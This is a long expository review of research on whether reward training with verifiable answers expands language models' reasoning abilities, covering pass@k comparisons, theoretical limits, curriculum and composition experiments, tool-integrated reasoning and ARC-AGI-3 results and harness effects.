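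The trained model is eighteen times as accurate as the base model with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts and eventually solves nearly every problem. The trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one reliable answer, while the base model suits someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check the answers automatically. In this example, training made the model more useful but also left it unable to solve four problems it could solve before.

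In practice, researchers draw $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of $k$ would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer among four attempts, a random pair misses it half the time, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

### Evidence that the base model could already do it

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME 2024. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, so both versions of each model got the same instructions.

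The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers also tested two models known for strong AIME results. One led its base model by nearly 30% with a single attempt, but lost the lead with more attempts. The same pattern appeared on programming and visual problems.

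They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training. These are its scores on competition problems that it did not train on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain with one attempt came in the first 150 training steps, while most of the loss at 256 attempts came afterwards. Part of the loss may be due to the trained model's answers becoming too similar. When the researchers made its sampling more random, to match the variety of the base model's output, it did slightly better but still fell behind the base model at large $k$.

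A model with a thousand attempts can succeed by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model had sound solutions for 23 of its 25.

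For AIME, the researchers first removed problems that the base model could occasionally get right without any reasoning. Of the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution for five out of six, leaving aside one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four out of six. The programming results are also unlikely to be due to luck, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

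The two versions mostly solved the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In one published range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, comparable to that of the solutions it was most likely to write, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

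Distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought solved considerably more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both were given. Distillation is next-token prediction with teacher forcing. So in this comparison, the objective that critics consider too simple for reasoning extended the range of problems the model could solve, while reinforcement learning narrowed it. But DeepSeek-R1, which produced the solutions, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

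The study has stronger evidence that reinforcement learning fails to expand the set of problems a model can solve than that it shrinks that set. With 256 attempts per problem on MATH500, all six reinforcement-learning algorithms it compared scored slightly above the base model, at 96.4% to 97.4% compared with 96.2%. On the competition problems in the table above, three scored higher than the base model and three lower, all within about two points. None of the six made many new problems solvable, but they did not always reduce the number the model could solve.

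### The invisible leash

Wu and colleagues gave the idea of a ceiling a mathematical form in *The Invisible Leash*, a 2025 paper. Their argument concerns a model's support, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. RLVR learns from responses that the model samples. The model never samples a response with zero probability, so no reward can reinforce it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

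$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) = 0$$

Training can double a probability of 0.001 as often as necessary, but doubling zero always gives zero.

However, language models hardly ever give a response a probability of exactly zero. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text made of those tokens is therefore in the support, including proofs that nobody has found, so the theorem taken literally rules out nothing. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with pass@k, since even random tokens would contain a correct solution after enough attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, random sampling would produce a particular ten-token answer once in $10^{50}$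 attempts on average.

Software can give unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero by discarding them before it samples. Yue and colleagues did this in their tests, keeping only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the distribution. But this limit comes from the sampling settings, and changing them changes which outputs are possible.

To apply to real models, the claim needs a threshold, such as "training cannot make a response common if the base model produces it less than once in a million attempts". The theorem doesn't imply this version of the claim. Nineteen doublings would raise a probability of one in a million to about one half. The practical obstacle is sampling the response at all. At that probability, a training run that samples 768 attempts per step would take about 1,300 steps, on average, to produce the first success.

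A response can also become more likely without being sampled. All of a network's responses depend on the same weights, so training on easy problems can raise the probability of a correct solution to a hard problem that the model has never attempted. The theorem would hold for a table that stored each response's probability separately, but a neural network generalises. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues' own experiments occasionally produced correct solutions that the base model could not produce.

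### Longer and staged training

Liu and colleagues, who developed the ProRL training method, argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report that ProRL's prolonged training extended what a model could solve on tasks where its base model did badly, especially puzzles about letters arranged in two dimensions. They add that this kind of evidence is hard to interpret when the training data mixes many kinds of problem, because it is hard to tell what the model learned from which, or whether the skill was new.

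Yao and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why longer training could help. Suppose a model can start a solution in three ways. In half of its attempts, it uses a familiar method that works 60% of the time. In 49%, it uses a poor method that works 10% of the time. In the remaining 1%, it uses a better method that works 90% of the time. In a simple case, the expected change in a method's score is

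$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\, \pi(v)\, A(v)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\pi(v)$ is how often the model uses the method, and $A(v)$ is the method's success rate minus the model's average success rate.

At first, the average success rate is 36%. The familiar method receives a push of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the better one only 0.01 × 0.54 = 0.005, because the model rarely tries it. Once the familiar method accounts for 98% of attempts and the others for 1% each, the average is almost 60%. The familiar method's push falls to 0.002, while the better method's is 0.003. Training would therefore narrow the model's range at first but could widen it later.

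The account holds only if the model still sometimes uses the better method after the early stage. If that method's probability falls to one in a million, the model may never sample it again. In Yue and colleagues' run, performance at 256 attempts was still falling after 450 steps, so longer training doesn't always help. Yao and colleagues propose updating the model only on attempts that do worse than the group average, which spreads probability over alternatives to whatever has just worked. They report that this method achieves competitive accuracy and preserves most of the base model's variety.

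Sun and colleagues produced the clearest case of a model learning to solve problems it had always failed. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In their version, the solution is a program in a small language they invented, and the prompt includes the language's rules. One family of puzzles requires a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given pattern of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

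The starting model, Qwen3-4B, had already gone through instruction training. It solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After 12,800 failures, its average chance of success was probably below about 0.02%. Ordinary RLVR did not improve it, because every attempt received the same reward of zero.

The researchers then gave partial credit for the proportion of test cases that a program passed. This reward alone soon stopped helping, and almost no programs passed every test. But it had moved the model close enough to a solution that it occasionally wrote a program that did. The researchers then switched back to a reward for passing every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would have supplied about four correct programs per step to learn from. The success rate then rose abruptly, and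 the trained model solved all the test puzzles.

Partial credit gave the model information that a plain check of the final answer doesn't provide, but the reward program supplied no solutions, so the model had to find one through its own attempts. The result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it could do in a realistic number of attempts, though it doesn't show that this usually happens. On a harder family of puzzles, the same partial credit never led to a complete success.

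Easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they required a similar method. Practice on another kind of pattern matching prepared the model for the target puzzles, while practice on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. They trained the model on six basic types of problem. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two types it had only practised separately, compared with almost none before training. It did much worse as the problems got harder, and its score stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as noticing that certain starting conditions make the motion repeat exactly.

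### Adding a little help from a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to make ordinary mathematics problems learnable in a similar way. They first sampled each model 256 times per training problem to find which problems it could solve easily, rarely or not at all. They selected ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that were just too hard for it, and trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions to them. They then ran GRPO on a range of problems that included enough the model could sometimes solve. They repeated the whole procedure three times, measuring the model again at the start of each round.

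Across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and three benchmarks, the method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The original models did not solve 538 problems in 256 attempts per problem, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the originals had solved, so 350 remained unsolved.

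The teacher's solutions make this result hard to interpret. Yue and colleagues had already found that training a model to imitate a stronger one can extend the range of problems it solves, so the gains don't come from reinforcement learning alone. But the teacher supplied only a few dozen examples, far fewer than distillation normally uses.

Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models had already learned from a strong reasoning model, yet it solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers in the format the test required. Plain RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, while the curriculum version reached 33.3%. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the gap between the two versions is equivalent to one problem.

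### Sharper skills and longer solutions

A model can also gain the ability to solve long problems by becoming more reliable at short ones. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes the solution 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). At 70% per step, it completes the solution 17% of the time ($0.7^5$). Slightly more than doubling the accuracy of each step therefore makes a complete solution about 70 times as likely.

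Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this idea with invented symbolic tasks. In one, the model combines two settings of a cipher machine by adding their letters, with A as 0 and Z as 25, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. Another uses Rubik's cube moves. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on problems with one operation and tested them on problems with two to five.

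A problem counts as out of reach if a model fails all 128 attempts, which means the true success rate is probably below 3/128, or 2.3%. It counts as solvable if the model succeeds at least one time in eight. Reward training on single operations made 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems solvable, and the average success rate on those problems was about 60%. The models' accuracy on separate steps also predicted their accuracy on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

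None of the training problems had more than one operation, so the models could not have received rewards for complete solutions to the test problems. This is direct evidence against treating each response as if its probability changed on its own. Training also made models worse at some single operations they had previously done well, particularly the Llama and Gemma models.

Whether these models gained a new ability depends on how many attempts the original model gets. If it solves the five-step problem 0.24% of the time, it has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would probably class the problem as out of reach, while Yue and colleagues, who used up to 1,024 attempts on AIME, would probably class it as solvable. The first group would then count the same improvement as a new ability, and the second would count it as better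 sampling. Wang and colleagues accept something close to this, since they argue that improving the separate steps creates the ability to complete long solutions.

### Putting separate skills together

Combining skills may require more than getting each of them right. Yuan and colleagues studied this with artificial functions, and their paper's title describes the change as going from $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ to $f(g(x))$. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that models trained with rewards learned to handle new combinations of functions that the base model could not.

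In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) investigated when this works. They invented thousands of biographies so that no facts about the people could have appeared in earlier training data. Their test questions required a model to combine a fact it had memorised with one it had just read. For example, a model asked for the occupation of a new chief editor's business partner might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the partner from training.

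One copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned by imitation to directly answer questions that combined two skills, recalling facts and reading them from the prompt. It got 90% right when the chain of relationships was familiar from training, but only 18% when the chain included a kind of relationship it had never practised. Another copy, which learned only the two skills separately, scored 35% and 24% on the same two tests.

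The researchers then trained both copies with rewards on combined questions. The copy with the separate skills improved greatly and still outperformed its earlier version at 512 attempts. The copy that had started with combined questions improved much less, and its earlier version caught up at about 32 attempts. When a model had learned only one of the two skills, training with rewards did not make it generalise well.

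The copy with both skills also made different mistakes after reward training. Its first mistake had usually come early in the chain and involved a fact from the prompt, but now it usually came late and involved a memorised fact. Rewards had evidently made the copy better at moving between the prompt and its memory, but could not supply facts that it failed to recall.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new skills from simpler ones. "Create" is a little strong, because the copy with the separate skills already answered between a quarter and a third of the combined questions before it received any rewards. Those correct answers also explain how the reward training could get started. Still, the lead at 512 attempts is much better evidence that reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities than a higher score with one attempt would be.

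### Varying pretraining and rewards separately

In most of these experiments, researchers started with an existing model and could not know exactly what its pretraining text contained. Zhang and colleagues controlled both stages by pretraining networks of 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations, then training them with GRPO on problems of different lengths. They counted an attempt as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right, which excluded lucky guesses.

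On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved accuracy with one attempt but not with 128, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found. The networks had already nearly reached the maximum at 128 attempts. On longer problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy with 128 attempts by up to 42%. The most useful training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly more than those in pretraining, and the networks could still solve them occasionally. Training on these also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations.

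A second experiment varied the setting of the problems. The same arithmetic can describe animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and a network trained to do it in one setting may not be able to do it in the other. The researchers pretrained networks on long problems in one setting and varying amounts of simple two-operation problems in another. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning could not teach the networks to solve long problems in it. When it made up 1%, reinforcement learning taught them to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

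This is the strongest evidence that each stage depends on the other. In pretraining, the networks learned the basic operations and the vocabulary of the second setting, but not how to solve long problems in it. They learned that from rewards, and only when they already had the basics. On the harder problems, some correct solutions had different structures from those in the first setting, so the networks weren't simply copying old solutions with new nouns.

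An intermediate stage of next-token prediction also helped. For the same amount of computation, training on text with problems of 11 to 14 operations, followed by reinforcement learning, gave results 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Many recent base models, including Olmo 3, have had a stage like this, so a comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning may start from one that already has much of the relevant skill.

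### When rewards extend what a model can do

These studies suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve new problems under three conditions. The model must already have the component skills, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with biographies. Some of its attempts must receive a higher reward than others, which may require partial credit, easier problems or a few solutions from a teacher. Training must continue long enough for rare successes to become common, which took hundreds of steps on the Manufactoria puzzles.

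Yue and colleagues' negative results fit these conditions. Mathematics and programming are well covered in pretraining text, so their base models could solve most of the benchmark problems within a few hundred attempts. That left few problems for reinforcement learning to make newly solvable. On the problems that the models never solved, a reward for the final answer alone gave them nothing to learn from. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, larger training runs and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities that the base model lacks.

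Both camps can also accept that reward training doesn't create skills from nothing. In every successful case, the model could already perform single operations, do separate lookups, or write programs that passed some of the tests. The optimists count new combinations of such skills as new reasoning ability. That seems reasonable, since people also solve most new problems by combining methods they know. But the experiments provide little support for the stronger hope that rewards will lead a language model to entirely new kinds of method. The models that Sun and colleagues tested failed on problems that needed a different insight, which is evidence against that hope, at least for small models.

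It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the most capable systems. Zhang and colleagues' networks had 100 million weights, Cheng and colleagues' main model had 1.5 billion and Sun and colleagues' had 4 billion. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion, but the largest models have over a trillion, and companies may train them with rewards for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Larger base models probably have more component skills to combine. They may also solve more problems within a few hundred attempts, which would leave less for reinforcement learning to add. To compare a frontier system before and after reinforcement learning, outside researchers would need both versions, and commercial developers rarely release the earlier one.

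## What do tools and interaction with an environment add?

Tools let a language model run programs, search documents, or try an action and receive the result. Without them, it can use only its weights and the text in its context. Tools can help in three ways, and a benchmark score usually doesn't separate their effects.

Tools let a model calculate exactly, get new information and test its guesses. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423, so it made up a value, but a calculator returns the correct one in a single call. A model can't work out by reasoning alone who won a match played after its training ended, but it can search for the result. If a model guesses that a program crashes because it misreads dates, the model can change the code that reads them and run the program again.

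Tools can help a model answer more questions by providing exact calculation and new information, even if the model reasons no better. A failed test helps only if the model revises its guess.

### Answers that are out of reach in plain text

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give a mathematical argument that tools extend what a language model can do. They start from the "invisible leash", the claim that reward training can't take a model outside the set of responses its base version could already produce. They then imagine a function $H$ that assigns a fixed string of $m$ random bits to every input. Nobody can work out $H(x)$ from $x$, so a model without access to the function has to guess, and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. A model with a tool that computes $H$ needs one call. If $y$ is a complete solution that includes $H(x)$, then

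$$q_{\text{text}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

where $q_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{tool}}$ are the probabilities that the model writes $y$ without the tool and with it. For 20 bits, the chance of a correct guess is about one in a million. For 256 bits, it is about one in $10^{77}$.

Real functions aren't random in this sense. SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits, follows a fixed procedure that a model could work through in text, given enough tokens. For such functions the obstacle is length, which Lin and Xu address in a second argument. A program can check every whole number up to ten million with a loop of a few dozen tokens. Writing out the same check in prose takes ten million tokens even at one token per number. That is up to a thousand times the average length of Olmo 3's attempts in reinforcement learning. A model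 therefore can't finish the prose version within any realistic length limit, whatever it knows.

The argument is convincing for loops, but in some other cases it undercounts the tokens a model needs. Lin and Xu count only a few tokens for solving a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, because one line of Python solves it. This assumes that the million coefficients are already in the interpreter's memory. If the problem is given as text, the model has to copy them into its program first.

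The proof of Lin and Xu's main theorem also has a gap. The theorem is that the set of responses to which a model gives at least a threshold probability $\varepsilon$ is strictly larger with the tool. Lin and Xu argue that no response leaves the set, because the model can decline to use the tool and so can still write anything the text-only model can. But this shows only that the probability of each response stays above zero, not that it stays at or above $\varepsilon$. Suppose a text-only model writes a certain solution 2% of the time. Given an interpreter, it uses the interpreter in nine of ten attempts, so it writes that solution only 0.2% of the time. If the threshold is 1%, adding the tool has removed the solution from the set.

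Dropping the threshold would close this gap but create another, because the text-only model already gives every finite text some probability. Lin and Xu have therefore proved that nothing is lost and that something is gained, but under different definitions. A careful choice of problem and threshold could probably fix the theorem.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not show that tools make a model reason better. The proof assumes that both systems use the same language model, so the model's own ability is the same in each. People with calculators also reach more answers than people without them, but that isn't evidence that calculators improve logic. The model has to work out which program to write, and only experiments can measure how well it does that.

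### Python in competition mathematics

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with rewards on 10,000 mathematics problems and let it run Python code as it reasoned. They compared it with a text-only model on two years of AIME problems and on the 512 hardest automatically checkable problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once.

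| Problems | Attempts | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 256 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

Yue and colleagues found that reward-trained models lose their lead over their base models as the number of attempts grows. The model with Python stayed ahead throughout. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so the model's lead there at 256 attempts is two or three problems. The Omni-MATH result is much stronger. Of the 512 problems, about 79 (15.4%) were solved only by the model with Python, and about 9 (1.8%) only by the text-only model.

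The comparison may not isolate the effect of the tool. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model with rewards, but they label the text-only model in these results "Qwen3 8B", which could mean the version without that training. If so, the training might explain some of the gap. But reward training on text alone usually adds little at 256 attempts, so Python is the more likely cause of the gap there. Both models were also limited to 16,384 tokens per response, which is a bigger handicap for a model that has to write out its calculations.

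Python seems to help with more than arithmetic. To test this, Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 to 5 by how far a standard algorithm would solve it. As expected, Python's advantage was largest on problems that were easy to program. But on problems rated 2.5 or lower, which call for mathematical insight more than computation, the model with Python still solved about 9% more than the model without it when each had 256 attempts per problem.

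One of their transcripts shows what the tool adds to such a problem. A polygon has $m$ sides of one length and $n$ sides of another, and fits inside a circle whose radius is the sum of the two lengths. The question is how many pairs $(m, n)$ up to 100 allow this. The model worked out in text that a polygon exists whenever

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

has a solution with $x$ between 0 and 1, other than one half. It then wrote a program to check all 10,000 pairs, got a count of 940 and gave that as its answer. The geometric idea came from the model, and the program replaced the rest of the argument. Its check wasn't a proof, since it looked only for a change of sign between the ends of an interval and could miss an equation with two solutions inside it.

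This makes the 9% weak evidence that Python improves abstract reasoning. The ratings describe how much insight a problem's usual solution needs, but the scoring checks only the final answer. A model that can try thousands of cases may find the answer without having the insight, although that is still a legitimate way to solve the problem.

Lin and Xu also tried to make the model experiment more by adding a small bonus for correct solutions that used code early. The model then first called Python about 1,000 tokens into its response, instead of about 4,000, and its average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median rose from 2 calls to 13. Accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same, so more experimenting didn't help on these problems, at least for a model of this size.

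### Searches that depend on each other

Some questions take more than one search to answer. To find the nationality of a film's director, a model has to find the director's name and then search for that person. More attempts at a single search won't help much, because the second search depends on the result of the first. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents*, therefore extend pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to $T$ rounds of tool use.

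They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 200 training questions from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia passages. One copy of the model learned by imitating expert search sequences for the 200 questions. Another practised on the same questions with a reward for correct answers. The researchers then tested the models on 100 new comparison questions, where the two searches are independent, and 100 new chained questions, like the one about the director. As a control, they added 100 mathematics problems without any tool. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where the tool was available.

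| Problems | Original model | Imitation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Chained searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On questions that required chained searches, the reward-trained model solved five that the original model never solved and failed on one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reward training with tools extends what a model can do, whereas studies of mathematics without tools usually find that reward training does not.

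A difference of five to one could easily be chance. If the two models were equally good, each of the six questions that only one of them solved would be equally likely to favor either model, like a coin toss. Six tosses split 5 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, with a probability of 14/64, or about 0.22. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost. The probability of a split at least that uneven is about 0.04, though nobody planned that test in advance.

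There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two kinds of training. The reward-trained model solved nine chained questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and the reverse happened once. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.02. The imitation-trained model's searches had also become much less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, it used about 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the reward-trained one. It seems to have lost some of the alternatives by learning to copy a few scripted sequences.

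Other results in the study count against a large effect. With a single attempt, the reward-trained model did slightly worse than the original on chained questions (33.5% versus 36.3%), even though it was rewarded for getting single attempts right. A variant of the training with a small bonus for retrieving new passages gained four questions and lost three. As in the studies without tools, the original model may have been able to answer a question that it missed in every attempt.

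The models also didn't learn to search further. Both the original and the reward-trained model got nearly all the benefit of searching from the first two rounds. Zhai and colleagues say that training mainly made the model more likely to use the strategies it already had that more often led to a right answer. They still say this extended its abilities, as measured by what it can solve in 64 attempts. The study used one model, one training run of each kind, and a search tool that chose among only ten passages per question, so its results for the method are promising but preliminary.

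### Games without instructions

A search tool returns facts that somebody has already written down. Learning by experiment is harder, because the model has to decide what to try and work out what the result means. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC grid puzzles, tests this with simple games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, infer that the key controls it, and later discover that the block can't cross a certain colour. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers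 or familiar symbols. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it.

A program could complete a level by trying everything, so completion alone isn't enough for a good score. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built a program that did roughly this on an early version of the test. It kept a map of the states it had visited and explored them systematically, without any training. It completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games, well ahead of the language models of the time.

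The scoring therefore counts actions. If a person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the machine needs $a$, the score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human number. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves.

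The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation keeps private. These are the best results over time with its standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface:

| Model | Reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first score has been revised. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The human standard was then the second-best of ten players, and the foundation later switched to the middle performer among those who completed the level. The effect of that change is small compared with the rise from less than 1% to 62.7% in six months.

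### What a model can carry from one move to the next

A model that experiments on its environment benefits only if it retains the results. OpenAI examined this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

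OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning from turn to turn and having the model continue from a summary when the record grew too long. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

This result also bears on whether a chain of thought matters. The model had the same weights in both conditions but could use more of its earlier thinking and experience in one than in the other. Its performance dropped sharply without that material, so its later moves depended on it. OpenAI reports the final scores for both changes together, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reasoning and how much from the summaries.

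The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. The foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares the standard harness with a "Provider Adapter" that keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records. With the adapter, Astra scored up to 99.9% on the private games. The table shows the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
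|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model did twice as well with reasoning effort set to "none" as with it set to "low". This is possibly because at "none" the model does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at "low" it does some of it in hidden text, which the harness discards. The foundation didn't test this explanation. With the adapter, the effort setting made almost no difference.

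Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind search is therefore unlikely to explain its results. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when they won. It now says that frontier models tend either to fail to understand how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

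### Choosing what to test

Astra's notes from the games contain something close to explicit hypotheses. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned, in a compact notation of its own. The foundation also ran it with PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and patrols as it encountered them. Another of its programs compared predicted positions with observed ones, so a wrong rule would show up as a failed prediction, as a wrong theory does in an experiment.

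The foundation selected these examples, so they don't show how often the model works this way. But in the standard harness, the notes probably affect the moves, because the model has almost no other way to carry a conclusion from one turn to the next.

A mathematical transcript from Lin and Xu shows how such testing can go wrong. The task is to find the largest $\lambda$ such that, given two related cubic polynomials with positive coefficients, at least one always has a root $a + bi$ with $|b| \ge \lambda |a|$. The model guessed $\sqrt{3}$ from a simple case. It used Python to find the roots in three other cases and saw no smaller ratio $|b|/|a|$. It then wrote a general proof that every nonreal root has a ratio of at least $\sqrt{3}$.

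Lin and Xu present this as successful exploration, but the proof is wrong. It treats a term as positive that is negative whenever $a$ is negative. The polynomial $z^3 + 3z^2 + 3.01z + 1.01$ has positive coefficients and the roots $-1 \pm 0.1i$, for which the ratio is only 0.1. The other polynomial may still have a suitable root in that case, so the counterexample refutes the proof but not the answer of $\sqrt{3}$. The model had tested its guess on a few convenient cases and never looked for a counterexample to its general claim. An interpreter runs the tests the model writes but doesn't supply better ones. In a game, by contrast, a player who relies on a wrong rule soon gets stuck.

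### Does practice in one setting carry over to another?

If acting in an environment taught a model to reason better in general, the model should also improve on other kinds of tasks. The control in the study by Zhai and colleagues shows no sign of this. After training on search questions, the reward-trained model solved 84 of the 100 mathematics problems, the same number as before, with three gained and three lost. The imitation-trained model solved five more than the original and lost none, but a result that lopsided has a probability of about 0.06 by chance, and there is no clear reason why copying searches would help with algebra. Two hundred questions about Wikipedia passages is also very little training to expect a general improvement from.

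When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it argued more broadly that reasoning models work well only in fields where the base model has enough knowledge and where training can check answers exactly, and that human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's results count against a strict version of this claim, since the private games use mechanics that are supposed to differ from anything public. But the format of the games has been public since a preview in summer 2025, so a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. The foundation believes something like this happened with the earlier grid puzzles, by accident or on purpose.

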